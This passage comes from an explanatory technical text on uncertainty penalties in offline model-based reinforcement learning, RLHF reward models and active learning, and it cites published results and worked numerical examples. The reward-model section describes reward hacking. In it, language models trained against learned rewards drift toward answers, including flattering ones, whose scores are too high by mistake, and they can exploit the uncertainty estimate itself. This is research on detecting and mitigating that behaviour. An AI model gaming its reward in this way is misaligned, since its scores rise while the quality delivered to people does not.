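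In practice, nobody knows such a u. Yu and colleagues instead use the largest noise standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, and acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. They compare it with other penalties on two standard tasks and two that require behaviour absent from the records. The table gives the average total reward.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, standard | Walker, standard | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at 30° |
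|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True model error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |

On the standard half-cheetah task, the penalties made no real difference to the average. On the two new tasks they made a large difference, and the noise penalty did better than the disagreement penalty. Its advantage doesn't seem to come from taking the largest of the learned standard deviations, because using their average worked equally well in a separate comparison on the jumping task.

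The penalty was no longer enough when the task moved further from the recorded runs, in which the ant ran straight ahead. At 45°, MOPO earned 2,571, compared with 3,169 for the best recorded run under the new reward. At 60° it earned 841, about the same as the average recorded run, and at 90° it earned −503.

MOPO also failed on one of the standard data sets, a set of records from a one-legged hopping robot, many of them produced by a fully trained policy. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, MOPO scored 24, the penalty-free method it was based on scored 56, and imitating the recorded actions scored 112. In theory, MOPO should roughly match the recorded behaviour if its penalty is a valid limit on the model's error, so the noise penalty was probably not a valid limit there.

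Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several penalties with the true error. They trained models on one data set and tested them on records of the same robot behaving differently. MOPO's noise penalty had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.78 for the half-cheetah and 0.71 for the hopper, compared with 0.82 and 0.79 for an ensemble's total standard deviation. On states reached by policies that had exploited the model's errors, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.73 for MOPO's penalty and 0.61 and 0.79 for the total standard deviation. MOPO's penalty was thus somewhat worse, but still informative.

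All the better penalties were worse at identifying states far from the data than large errors, and some distant states got low uncertainty. This helps where the model predicts those states accurately, because a penalty based on distance alone would steer a policy away from them.

Lu and colleagues also tuned the type of penalty, its strength λ, the number of networks and the length of the simulated sequences for each of twelve data sets. This raised the average score to 65.2, from 34.2 in their run of MOPO. The tuned settings used an ensemble's total variance or standard deviation for nine data sets and MOPO's noise penalty for three. One of those three was the hopping data set on which MOPO had failed. Raising λ from 1 to 39, lengthening the simulated sequences and adding networks increased the score there from 25 to 106. The noise penalty could evidently work on that data set, but only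 with different settings. Lu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to tune λ for each task in practice. When they used the ensemble standard deviation with the same settings for all twelve data sets, the average score was 49.0.

Later methods have mostly emphasised epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to real robots and penalises predictions with high epistemic uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted uncertainty penalties as measuring noise, epistemic uncertainty or both. According to *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), estimating penalties from random samples also adds randomness, often enough to interfere with training.

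### Reward models for language models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. It learns from people's ratings, often choices between two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores, which moves its answers away from those that people rated. As with the restaurant's distant sites, this training favours answers whose scores are too high by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but quality doesn't improve.

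In this setting, noise is disagreement between raters. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) distinguishes reward models that output a variance for this disagreement from Bayesian ones that estimate uncertainty about their own weights. Only the Bayesian models are designed to detect answers unlike the rated ones. Suppose raters are split over a blunt but accurate answer, while a strange answer full of flattery resembles nothing they have seen. A penalty based on the noise estimate could lower the blunt answer's score considerably and leave the flattering answer's score almost unchanged.

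Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several common penalties from one formula. They replace a single score with a distribution of plausible rewards r and use the pessimistic reward

−β log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where β is the strength of a separate penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If three reward models score an answer 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3. The formula gives 2.9 for β = 10, 2.0 for β = 1 and 1.1 for β = 0.1. It therefore approaches the mean when β is large and the worst score when β is small. For a normal distribution it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The formula determines how to use the uncertainty, but it can't repair a distribution that includes only the raters' disagreement.

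*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) modifies GRPO, a training method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. It estimates uncertainty with conformal prediction and uses the estimates to reweight the comparisons. The paper reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three collections of human and AI feedback. However, training deliberately changes the answers, which breaks the exchangeability that the conformal guarantee requires, so the method has to be judged by its experiments.

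Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines an ensemble's disagreement with the variation between raters and gives the reward less weight when either is high. In the best case, the method reduced reward hacking by 93.6% compared with nine other methods, but the tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, not language models.

Reward models in an ensemble also share mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that all members make some of the same mistakes even when they were pretrained differently. A penalty for disagreement cannot correct these mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises answers whose features inside the reward model are far from those of the language model's answers before this stage of training. This distance has nearly the same form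 as leverage in linear regression, so it can be large even when every reward model would give the same score. But it would miss a difference that the features don't represent.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines language models trained first on fixed data and then on their own new answers. It reports that keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage can increase reward hacking once the model reaches unfamiliar answers, although researchers often assume this makes the second stage safer. To study the cause, the paper used the disagreement between three reward models, each with 1.7 billion parameters.

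Training can also exploit the uncertainty estimate. Once the reward includes a penalty for uncertainty, the highest-scoring answers tend to be those with an overestimated reward and an underestimated uncertainty. According to the online survey on uncertainty and alignment, every method is likely to have this weakness, but it is worse when the same output provides both the prediction and its uncertainty.

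There is still little basis for recommending one method in general. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared reward models with uncertainty estimates and found that the best method depended on the case. It chose to evaluate the estimates on their own, without the later training of language models, so its results don't show which estimate would best prevent reward hacking.

### Choosing what to measure next

When someone can collect more data, high uncertainty can be a reason to choose an input rather than avoid it. In active learning, a program uses uncertainty this way to select examples for people to label. This works only if the uncertainty is epistemic, because more labels don't reduce noise.

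Suppose the restaurant can pay for one test ride. It could test a route over a railway crossing, where it has already recorded 100 trips. The noise variance there is 9, and the restaurant estimates the route's average time from those trips alone, so the variance of that estimate is 9/100, or 0.09. Or it could test the 20-kilometre trip, where the noise variance is 1 and the variance due to the uncertain line is 2.14.

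| Test ride | Noise variance | Doubt before the ride | Doubt after the ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway crossing | 9 | 0.0900 | 0.0891 |
| 20 kilometres | 1 | 2.14 | 0.68 |

Choosing the test ride with the highest noise leads to the railway crossing, where a ride teaches almost nothing. Choosing by total variance leads there too, since the total is 9.09 for the crossing and 3.14 for the 20-kilometre trip. Total variance is the right basis for an interval around one delivery time, but not for choosing a test ride. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty leads to the 20-kilometre trip, where a ride removes about two thirds of that uncertainty.

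Chua and colleagues warn of the same mistake in robot exploration. A program that can't distinguish noise from a lack of data may keep choosing actions with unpredictable results to gain information, even though more data won't reduce the variation. They left exploration guided by epistemic uncertainty to future work.

The estimate of epistemic uncertainty also has to be good enough to guide the choice, as Foong and colleagues' poor results on the naval propulsion data showed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports similarly poor results for language reward models. In 2022, Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on resampled data and used the disagreement among members to choose which comparisons to label. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors. They thought this was partly because the members were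 too similar, having all started from the same language model.
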